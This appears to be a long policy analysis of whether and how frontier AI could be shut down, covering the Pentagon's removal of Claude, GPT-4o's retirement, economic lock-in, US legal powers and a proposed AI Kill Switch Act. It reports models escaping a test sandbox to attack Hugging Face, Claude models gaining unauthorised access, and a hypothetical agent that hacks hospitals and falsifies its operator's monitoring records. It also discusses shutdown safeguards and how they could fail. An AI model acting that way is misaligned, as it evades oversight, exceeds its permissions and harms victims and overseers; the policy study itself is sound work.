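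In early March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence, CBS News reported. She allowed exemptions where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August and Davies's 180 days on 2 September, but the count was restarted in a second memo, dated 2 April and obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), which moved the deadline to 29 September.

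Some units were quicker. A Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools (carried by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The removal took longer than planned because Claude was part of so many systems (정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026).

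### What the courts did

The Pentagon had acted under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the order and one of the two designations in late March, about a month after they began. On 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. She pointed out that days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The day after the formal designation, Michael was still emailing the company about a contract, writing "we are very close here".

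In Washington, a federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the second designation because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk, partly because built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing some tasks government users requested, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The dissenting judge argued that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic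 asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

Lin's decision left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers, so the military could keep replacing Claude whichever court was right about the label. The rulings had more effect on the civilian ban, which agencies had carried out within hours but a judge suspended within weeks.

### What took seven months

The military could have blocked Claude in a day, as the personnel office did. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple. The surrounding work was slow because staff had to remove each connection to other software separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews in an organisation where, Kahn said, even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Kahn also worried that users, having learned where Claude tended to go wrong, would keep checking for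 its mistakes while the new model made different ones.

The seven months were therefore the time the Pentagon took to replace Claude without losing the functions it performed. Civilian agencies had less to lose by dropping Claude, because OpenAI's and Google's models were already available for unclassified work and gave most offices something similar. As at Chernobyl and Metsamor, the availability of a substitute mattered more than the authority to give the order.

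The government called Claude a national security risk and then used it in a war, but this is weak evidence that the military would keep using an AI it considers dangerous. Officials may not have believed their own label, and Lin thought they did not. The danger they described was also that Anthropic might sabotage or disable the model, not that the model might act against its users. An official who believed Claude was choosing targets in order to harm American troops would have had a much stronger reason to switch it off that night.

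The episode is better evidence about who can shut a model down. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude during a military operation. But according to evidence that the government did not rebut, once a copy of Claude is running on the military's systems, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what users ask it. Only the military and its contractors could shut down these copies, so AI companies may be unable to turn off every copy of a dangerous model.

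The Pentagon also responded to its dependence by making itself harder to cut off. Michael called reliance on a single model a mistake and said he wanted several suppliers on the same terms, because "I need redundancy". OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the blacklisting, and the Pentagon has since expanded its work with xAI and Google. One company could have deprived the military of new models when Claude was the only model available, but now all of the suppliers would have to refuse. This protects soldiers if a supplier changes its mind, but it also makes it harder for a supplier to stop a harmful use of AI by withdrawing.

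The government also remained interested in Anthropic. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a new model offered for defensive cybersecurity. Lin's ruling cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying it that month, while other parts of the department were still removing Claude. Lin's suspension of the order was in force by then, so the agency was not defying the ban. But the deployment does suggest that a ban on a useful AI becomes harder to maintain when a better one is released.

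### The return of GPT-4o

Ordinary users resisted OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without notice. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o. Others thought of it as a friend or partner and wrote about losing it as a bereavement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised within about a day to restore it for paying customers, and it was back within a week. He also wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people relied on for their work.

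OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, this time permanently. In its announcement, the company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could be hundreds of thousands of people, and many of them protested again.

The main change after six months was that fewer people minded. New conversations had started with a GPT-5 model by default, free users had never got GPT-4o back, and OpenAI had given its later models a warmer manner and let users adjust it. The first attempt took everyone's model away at once, but by the second, most people had already moved to the replacement without having to decide anything. A company could hardly find a better way to retire a model quietly, but this method takes half a year and works only if there is a newer model for users to move to.

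An earlier episode shows that a withdrawal can be easy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it restored the previous version within days. Hardly anyone objected, because users got back the version they had been using the week before.

GPT-4o was not dangerous in the way that would call for an off-switch, but it may have done harm. In November 2025 families filed lawsuits alleging that its intimate, agreeable style had contributed to suicides. If they are right, some of the people most attached to the model may have been among those most at risk from it. Sourbut expected that people would fight for an AI they regard as a friend, and this has already happened on a small scale, even though the model did not try to organise its defenders.

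OpenAI's retreat shows only that a fairly small number of users can get a withdrawal reversed when the company has no strong reason to go through with it. Keeping an old model for paying subscribers pleased them and cost the company little. Nobody had told OpenAI that GPT-4o was about to cause a disaster, and no government had ordered the removal.

### How much work depends on AI

Military analysts and GPT-4o's admirers could all switch to another AI. If every frontier model stopped, people would have to fall back on older software and their own labour, and the extent of the disruption would depend on how much work AI had been doing.

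In late 2026 most people and companies did not rely heavily on AI. A quarter of American businesses used it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies saw any effect from AI on their operating profit, the same share as before.

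The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much people depend on it. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish an email twice a year would not notice a shutdown, but a programmer who has stopped writing code by hand might not be able to finish the week's work. One American official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, which do not allow AI agents. That is one person's impression, but a few million people like that would lose more in a shutdown than everyone who uses AI occasionally.

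For a rough estimate, suppose each of the 16% who use AI daily would need an extra hour to do an eight-hour day's work without it. The country would lose 16% of one eighth, or 2%, of its working time. If they each needed four extra hours, it would lose 8%. Neither figure includes the loss of AI that runs in the background of other products, or the time people would spend working out what had broken.

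These losses are much smaller than those Armenians suffered without their reactor. On present figures, a rich country that gave up frontier AI would be less productive but would still have heat and light, provided the authorities stopped only the models and left ordinary computing running. If they cut power to whole data centres, they would also take down the websites, payment systems and business software housed there, and losing those could easily affect the public more than losing AI.

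### How much money depends on it

Adoption figures greatly understate the financial stake, because investors have already paid for use that has not happened yet. Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total, about $740 billion, is 80% more than the four companies spent in 2025. Not all of it is for AI, but most of the growth is. These four companies and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That figure includes leases of up to 30 years.

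The largest cloud companies are increasingly borrowing to pay for AI. They were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank of England warned in November that the financing of AI was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one place more likely to spread. Circular financing includes deals in which a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its customer.

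The Bank was worried that AI would earn less than investors expect, and a long shutdown would be an extreme case of that. At a rate of 5%, $300 billion of bonds costs $15 billion a year in interest, whether or not the data centres are running. Amazon and Microsoft could pay their share out of other business, but a smaller company that had borrowed to build one data centre for one AI customer could not. Its lenders might ask the government for a rescue like AIG's in 2008.

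Estimates of what AI adds to American economic growth vary widely. The economist Jason Furman calculated in 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up only 4% of the economy but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. That category includes a lot of equipment unrelated to AI. Furman also thought that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have raised growth elsewhere enough to make up about half of the lost growth. Some of the investment also goes to imports, and money that an American company spends on chips made in Taiwan adds to Taiwan's output rather than America's. After allowing for imports, Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs put the contribution of AI investment to American growth in 2025 at basically zero.

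Both estimates cover spending on data centres and chips, and neither includes what people would lose if the finished models were switched off. The four companies' planned $740 billion is a little over 2% of American output. If all of that spending stopped, the direct loss of output would at first be less than that, because much of the money goes abroad. Falling share prices, unpaid debts and layoffs would add to the damage, but nobody can estimate these with much confidence.

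### A day, a month and a year

Who would lose most from a shutdown depends on how long it lasts. The table is a judgement based on the figures above, and it assumes that every frontier model stops while other computing continues.

| Length | Who loses most | What softens the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A day | Daily users with urgent work, customers of automated services, people attached to a chatbot | Most work can wait |
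| A month | Software firms, companies that have replaced staff with AI, armed forces and cyber defenders | Overtime, older software, people who still know how to do the work |
| A year | AI companies, their lenders and shareholders, chipmakers, builders of data centres | Cheaper electricity and memory chips, and more work for people |

A stop of one day would be mainly a nuisance. Companies already live with occasional failures of online services, and by the calculation above the lost working time would be a few per cent of one day. Investors could ignore the stop if they were sure it would end on time, but that is a lot to assume. The American government reopened the airspace two days after the attacks of September 2001 with new security measures in place, but the operators of a frightening AI might not know what to fix.

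A month into a shutdown, the losses would depend on whether people had kept their skills. A software firm that still had experienced programmers would slow down, while one that had dismissed them would have to rehire at the same time as its competitors. Armed forces and cyber defenders would care more about whether their opponents had lost as much as they had than about the size of their own losses. If criminals kept copies of a capable model that security teams had to give up, they could do a lot of damage in a month, and defenders would have good reason to demand an exemption from the start. The Pentagon's exemptions for Claude, which cover work with no alternative, show what that demand might look like.

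The harm from a year-long shutdown would be mostly financial. A chip with a useful life of about six years would lose a sixth of it while idle, and companies would have to pay rent on buildings that earned nothing. Some AI companies would probably not survive. Workers outside the industry might be hardly worse off after a year than after a month, once they had relearned the skills they needed, and some would be better off because employers needed them again. This could make a long shutdown hard to sustain, because the heaviest losses would by then fall on a few rich, well-organised companies, which are much better placed to lobby than millions of people who each lose an hour a day.

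All these losses are likely to grow. If the share of employees who use AI daily doubled and companies stopped training people to work without it, a month-long shutdown in a few years could do as much harm as a year-long one would now. As of late 2026, lock-in is strong among investors and in parts of the military, but still fairly weak in most workplaces.

### Who would fight to keep AI on

The AI industry has prepared for political battles over regulation. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who oppose strict state regulation of AI. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to a group that favours more regulation. But a company that wants rules about testing could still oppose an order that would end its revenue, and no large AI company has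 asked for such an order.

The armed forces may be a bigger obstacle to a shutdown than the companies. In the dispute over Claude, the Pentagon demanded fewer limits on AI and threatened to compel a company to supply it. An appeals court was then reluctant to interfere in wartime. Anyone who tried to shut down AI during a war would probably face the same demand from the military and find the courts just as reluctant to intervene.

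Both groups' best argument is rivalry with China. The White House called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*, and a country that believes it is in a race will not want to stop alone. The argument is strong against a shutdown in one country, because AI would carry on elsewhere, but much weaker against a shutdown that China joined or against switching off one system that threatened everybody. Politicians who invoke China do not always distinguish between these cases.

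### Voting against data centres

The public, by contrast, is wary of AI and increasingly hostile to data centres. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. By February 2026 state legislators had also proposed moratoria on new data centres in at least six states, including New York, where a bill would stop permits for at least three years. In a Politico poll in September, half of American adults favoured a pause.

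The local votes were mostly about things other than AI, so they don't show that Americans are ready to turn it off. Opponents of data centres complain of electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Someone who objects to a noisy data centre near their home may not object to the same building in another state, or to the AI inside it.

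Refusing a new data centre is also a much smaller step than closing an old one. The neighbours give up some future tax revenue and perhaps a few jobs, but they can still use AI that runs elsewhere, and nobody has to dismiss staff or default on a loan. Closing a working data centre takes something away from people who already have it and know they would lose it. For much the same reason, Ukraine's parliament struggled to keep to the date it had readily set for closing Chernobyl.

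Local bans on new data centres push construction elsewhere, as China's ban on Bitcoin mining did. If so many places refused that companies ran out of sites, growth would slow, but every model now running would keep running. Existing data centres would become more valuable because computing would be scarce, so their owners would have even more reason to resist closing them. A moratorium could still help indirectly by limiting how much money and work depended on AI, which would make switching something off later less costly.

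The poll is more relevant to an off-switch, but a pause usually means that developers stop building more capable models while people keep the ones they have. People can also favour a pause in a survey without giving anything up. The protests over GPT-4o suggest how people might react when a withdrawal affects them personally, although the protesters were a tiny minority of users. Support could rise after an AI disaster, at least for a while.

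Public hostility gives politicians a reason to act that they lacked a few years ago, and some have proposed laws on shutting down dangerous AI. So far, though, voters have succeeded only in blocking planned buildings. In the one case where a government ordered its own military to give up an AI it was using, the military kept using it through the first weeks of a war and stopped only when it had another AI.

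## Legal analysis: who could order a shutdown today

If the United States decided tomorrow that an AI had escaped its operator's control, neither federal nor state officials could cut its power quickly and lawfully, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, the October 2026 Brown University white paper by Colgan and colleagues. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, the authorities would realistically have to go to court.

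Officials can stop some AI faster by ordering its developer to switch it off. In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline worldwide within hours. The letter worked because Anthropic obeyed it and could withdraw the models. Cutting the power matters when no company can or will switch the AI off.

The white paper leaves out misuse and ordinary malfunctions, because in those cases the authorities can order the system's owner to act. It also leaves out any AI that can move to new computers faster than people can find it and issue an order. Colgan and colleagues think shutting down such a system is unlikely to work.

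### From monitoring to the power grid

The white paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder of six steps, and each can fail for its own reason.

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
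| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer does not control |
| Shut down the data centre | The site's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force others to cut the network | Internet carriers, exchange points and the building's operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Disconnect the site from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

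Revoking a password affects one program, while cutting a building's power affects every customer who rents space there. Officials would therefore want to try the narrower steps first, but each failed attempt takes time and may alert the AI.

Colgan and colleagues describe four situations in which the authorities would need to cut power through the grid. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons, or unable to because the AI is acting on its own. The AI may have used the developer's passwords and monitoring against it. Or people may not agree in time that they have lost control.

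A capable AI could bring about all four by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people who would otherwise stop it. The ladder is weaker than it looks because an AI trying to stay on would work to make the steps fail together.

### An agent that its developer cannot stop

Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. They don't rest their case on a threat to civilisation, because officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in such an emergency.

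In their example, a medium-sized firm licenses the weights of a frontier model and adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations. The agent runs on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The developer's licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates more accounts for itself and extracts payments that look like consulting fees. It also gives the firm false records, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

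The data centre's staff could stop this agent in minutes. But they would be cutting off a paying customer whose records looked normal, on the word of strangers, and might be sued if the strangers were wrong. A court order would protect them but would take time to obtain.

Developers already lack control over some copies of their models, such as the copies of Claude on the American military's own systems. Developers of downloadable models have even less control, because anyone can run a copy without telling them.

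The white paper identifies five problems that could make an order to cut the power fail. They include the difficulty of finding the agent's hardware, backup generators that keep a site running for hours or days, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Finding the hardware may be the hardest problem to solve, because police can guard a site and stop its fuel deliveries only if they know where it is.

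### Powers written for other emergencies

Existing federal emergency powers over electricity are mostly meant to keep it flowing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power stations and utilities to generate, connect and deliver electricity in an emergency, which makes it an awkward basis for cutting off one customer. Section 215A lets the secretary order measures to protect the grid after the president declares a grid security emergency, such as a cyberattack on the grid. That power might apply if an AI attacked power stations, but probably not if it stole from hospitals.

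The president has broader power over networks. Under the Communications Act of 1934, a president who has proclaimed a state or threat of war can close facilities for wire communication. No president has used this power to disconnect a data centre from the internet. If one tried, carriers would have to decide quickly whether a law written for telegraphs and telephones applied to them.

A federal judge can act quickly by issuing a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. In 2011 the Justice Department used such an order against Coreflood, a network of computers that criminals had infected with malware. The government replaced the criminals' control servers with its own, which sent infected machines a command to stop running the malware.

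Coreflood supports the white paper's view that courts are the realistic route, and suggests that a judge need not be the slowest part of the process. But in that case investigators had already identified the servers, and nobody had a legitimate business reason to keep them running. In the white paper's example, the government would first have to find out which firm's agent was responsible and where it was running. The firm might then sincerely tell the judge that its records showed no problem.

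### Eighteen days without Fable

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had turned down an informal request, but it obeyed a legal order the same evening.

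Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the department most likely relied on export controls. The department can send a company a letter imposing a licence requirement that takes effect immediately, without the usual public consultation. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country.

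These rules apply less clearly to people who only use a model online. Export law was written for technology like weights, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks the model a question. The department could argue that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology, but that would hardly justify blocking every answer unless the safeguards were failing. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers doubted the existing rules covered it.

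No court settled the question. Anthropic cooperated instead of suing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The government let a limited set of vetted users return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable was aligned with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

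This is the closest the United States has come to using an off-switch on frontier AI, and it worked very fast. But the shutdown was worldwide partly by accident. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have obeyed the letter and kept both models running for Americans. The letter would have been useless in the white paper's example, where the developer has no control over the dangerous copy.

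The shutdown was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but CEPA, a research organisation that studies relations between Europe and America, says it hurt cyber defenders. Allied governments had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The American government had given its own military six months to stop using Claude, but it gave Fable's users no notice. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, responded to the shutdown by saying that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". If other countries now build their own AI to avoid this, a future American order will apply to less of the world's AI.

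### The break-in at Hugging Face

A month later, a different incident prompted lawmakers to propose a purpose-built power. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

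Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. An outside vendor had mistakenly given Claude internet access, so it had not needed to escape. Some of these break-ins may have gone unnoticed for months, even though they happened during tests at a company that specialises in AI safety. While a break-in went unnoticed, nobody would have known to order a shutdown.

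California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The threat of such lawsuits may make companies more careful, but this one came about four months after the attack, so it is of little use as an emergency measure.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The bill would apply to companies that sell access to an AI system if training the system used more than $100 million worth of computing power and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

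These companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down completely. The homeland security secretary could order any of these measures after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would act through the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which would also write the detailed rules on what the law covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

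Before giving an order, the secretary would have to determine that one of four things had happened outside a test:

- The AI sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The AI did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The AI concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
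- The AI pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The company would have to obey the order as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, and warn users where it could. Government inspectors would check that it had complied. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force while the department decided. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

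A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. The maximum fine would ruin a company earning $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, but one earning $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day, could afford it for some time. The attorney general could also go to court to enforce the law, which might matter more to the larger company than the fine.

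As of early December 2026, the bill is not law and gives nobody any power. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If that fails, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

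### What the bill would miss

Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not have covered the incident that inspired it. The break-in began during a test, and the bill excludes anything that happens in "structured testing". Government lawyers could argue that an attack on a real company is no longer part of a test, even if it began as one. But OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. The bill applies to companies that offer a system to others and earn money from it, so it may not cover a model that only its developer uses. This gap is serious because leading laboratories often haven't released their strongest models.

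The bill probably wouldn't cover the white paper's example either, because a medium-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from its agent. The developer would meet that threshold but doesn't control the agent. CISA could close this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year.

Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would do it. This bill does better because it would require companies to keep a working switch and inspectors to check that an order had been carried out. But it would give no new power over data-centre operators, internet carriers or electric utilities outside its definitions, so it adds to the middle of the ladder and leaves the last two steps largely unchanged.

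The bill also conflicts with a presidential memorandum issued a week before the Fable letter. The memorandum directs national security agencies to prevent companies from being able to disable any AI system that American forces depend on. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, with no exemption for the military. If both took effect, a developer that supplied the armed forces might not know which to obey. Congress could resolve this by giving the military its own switch for its own copies, but the people controlling that switch would have the most reason to keep the AI running.

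### Power cuts in Texas and a refusal in Britain

Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in June 2025, deals with cutting power to data centres and other customers that use 75 megawatts or more. Those connecting after 2025 need equipment that lets their utility cut them off when the grid is so short of power that some customers have to go without. In an emergency, the grid operator can also tell large sites to use less electricity or switch to their own generators.

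The law is meant to save electricity for other users, so a site can comply by switching to its generators and keep its AI running. An official who wanted to stop the AI would also need an electricity shortage to justify the order. Still, the law puts remotely operated equipment in place and gives utilities practice using it, so Texas would have part of what it needs if lawmakers later created a power to stop dangerous AI.

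The AI Now Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, wants something similar nationwide. In *Infrastructure Risk*, it asks lawmakers to direct the federal energy regulator to require procedures for forcing data centres to cut their power demand. The proposal is also meant to prevent blackouts.

In September 2026, the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). The headline quotes the argument that Britain would still be at the mercy of superintelligence created in America. This is a reasonable objection to Britain halting its own AI development alone, but a poor one to an emergency power over data centres in Britain, because officials would need a way to stop a dangerous agent running in one of them regardless of where its developer was based.

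### Hijacking and abuse

Critics of a compulsory switch worry about who else might use it. An article in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the American government proposed in 1993. The chip would have encrypted phone calls but let the authorities unlock them with keys held in reserve. Within about a year, a researcher found a flaw in the design, and the government eventually abandoned it. The article concludes, "You don't secure a system by building a way to break into it", and recommends compulsory security testing and clear liability rules instead.

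The comparison with the Clipper Chip fits some shutdown designs much better than others. The chip gave the government its own access to encrypted communications, whereas the Kill Switch Act would leave the company in control of the switch and let the government order its use. Companies can already turn off their own servers, and an intruder with enough access to misuse that ability could also do a lot of other damage, such as stealing the model's weights.

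A central shutdown switch would be riskier than a staffed emergency line to each company. ControlAI, a campaign group, argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that a regulator who learned of an imminent emergency would have no infrastructure for stopping several companies at once, and that a developer who spotted a problem in a competitor's system could need hours or days to reach the right people. A single government control linked to every company would solve this, but one break-in could then cut off AI for every hospital and bank that used it. Staffed emergency lines would be minutes slower but much harder to hijack.

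The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a science-fiction scenario in which an AI changes the passwords on its servers and locks its controllers out. The scenario is a good reason not to rely on software alone, since technicians with access to the power and network cables can disconnect them by hand without a password.

Political abuse is a more realistic worry than hijacking, because the Fable letter has already prompted concern about it. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated. Just Security describes a widespread suspicion that officials choose favourites for personal and political reasons. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that the government should be able to block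 dangerous models, but with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

The Kill Switch Act would give companies more protection than the Fable letter did. The secretary would need one of the four listed grounds, could order only a proportionate response and would have to explain it to Congress. But the department that gave the order would also decide the company's first appeal. Even an order that a court later overturned could keep a product offline for weeks, and a company with other business before the government might decide not to sue. Anthropic didn't sue, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts.

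### When is an AI out of control?

Klaassen and Frazier write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would shut down and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act specifies fairly well who would give the order, but its criteria for when a shutdown is justified are much too broad. Read literally, the bill would count a coding assistant that cheats to make its program pass a check as a loss-of-control scenario, because the assistant is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. An AI that copies its own weights without permission would fall into the same category.

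If the trigger were narrower and officials could act only after 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, they would have to wait for the disaster they wanted to prevent. The bill's third ground, concealment, lets them act on a warning sign, which is useful if a dangerous AI is likely to hide before it does harm. The requirement of a proportionate response also helps, since cheating on a check would hardly justify a nationwide shutdown. CISA could also publish examples of what would and would not lead to an order, so that companies and officials don't argue about definitions during an emergency.

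The reporting deadline is harder to defend. A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to tell the government. An AI that can copy its weights in half an hour could be running elsewhere two weeks before officials heard about it.

### Beyond the reach of an order

Even a clear and fast order reaches only the companies and machines authorities can identify. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful AI runs across many computers, so it has no single off-switch. Companies are therefore experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off their computing resources.

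Downloadable models are the clearest gap. The bill directs CISA to consider how developers release their weights, but no rule can give a developer control over a file that other people have already copied. To shut down those copies, officials would need the cooperation of whoever runs each machine, some of whom would be abroad.

An order to a known company is still useful, because the cases we know of so far have involved such companies. Anthropic switched Fable off within hours, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test that OpenAI had set up. For the white paper's harder case, officials could keep a register of large AI sites, with a contact at each who answers at night, and draft a court application in advance. Neither step would require a new power to cut off electricity.

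## Studies of a worldwide shutdown

An American order cannot switch off a copy of a dangerous AI that somebody else controls in another country. To stop AI in many countries at once, governments would have to cooperate, or one of them would need a weapon that reached everywhere. Researchers have studied the problem by drafting treaties, running simulated crises and assessing weapons of last resort.

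Much of the treaty work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Its researchers think AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, so they accept sacrifices that many governments would reject. The institute's papers on the subject also share authors, so they do not independently confirm one another.

### Stopping training and leaving existing AI on

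Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments that came to see further AI development as an unacceptable risk would still be able to restrain it. The plan Barnett assumes would stop developers from training more powerful models but let people go on using the ones they have. It comes from a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition with four main rules:

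- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model in 2024. Training runs above 10²² operations need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.
- Within 120 days, each country places every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000) in declared sites that inspectors can visit. Large data centres can stay where they are, in private hands.
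- Inspectors follow new chips from the fab to a declared site.
- Researchers may not work on making general-purpose AI more capable.

The limit on chips reinforces the limit on operations. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴, so a cluster too small to declare could train only a modest model in a reasonable time.

Better training methods would weaken these limits, so the treaty restricts research. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a job that needs 16 chips today would need only one in between about eight months and two and a half years. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits at once if new methods made them unsafe, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved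 it.

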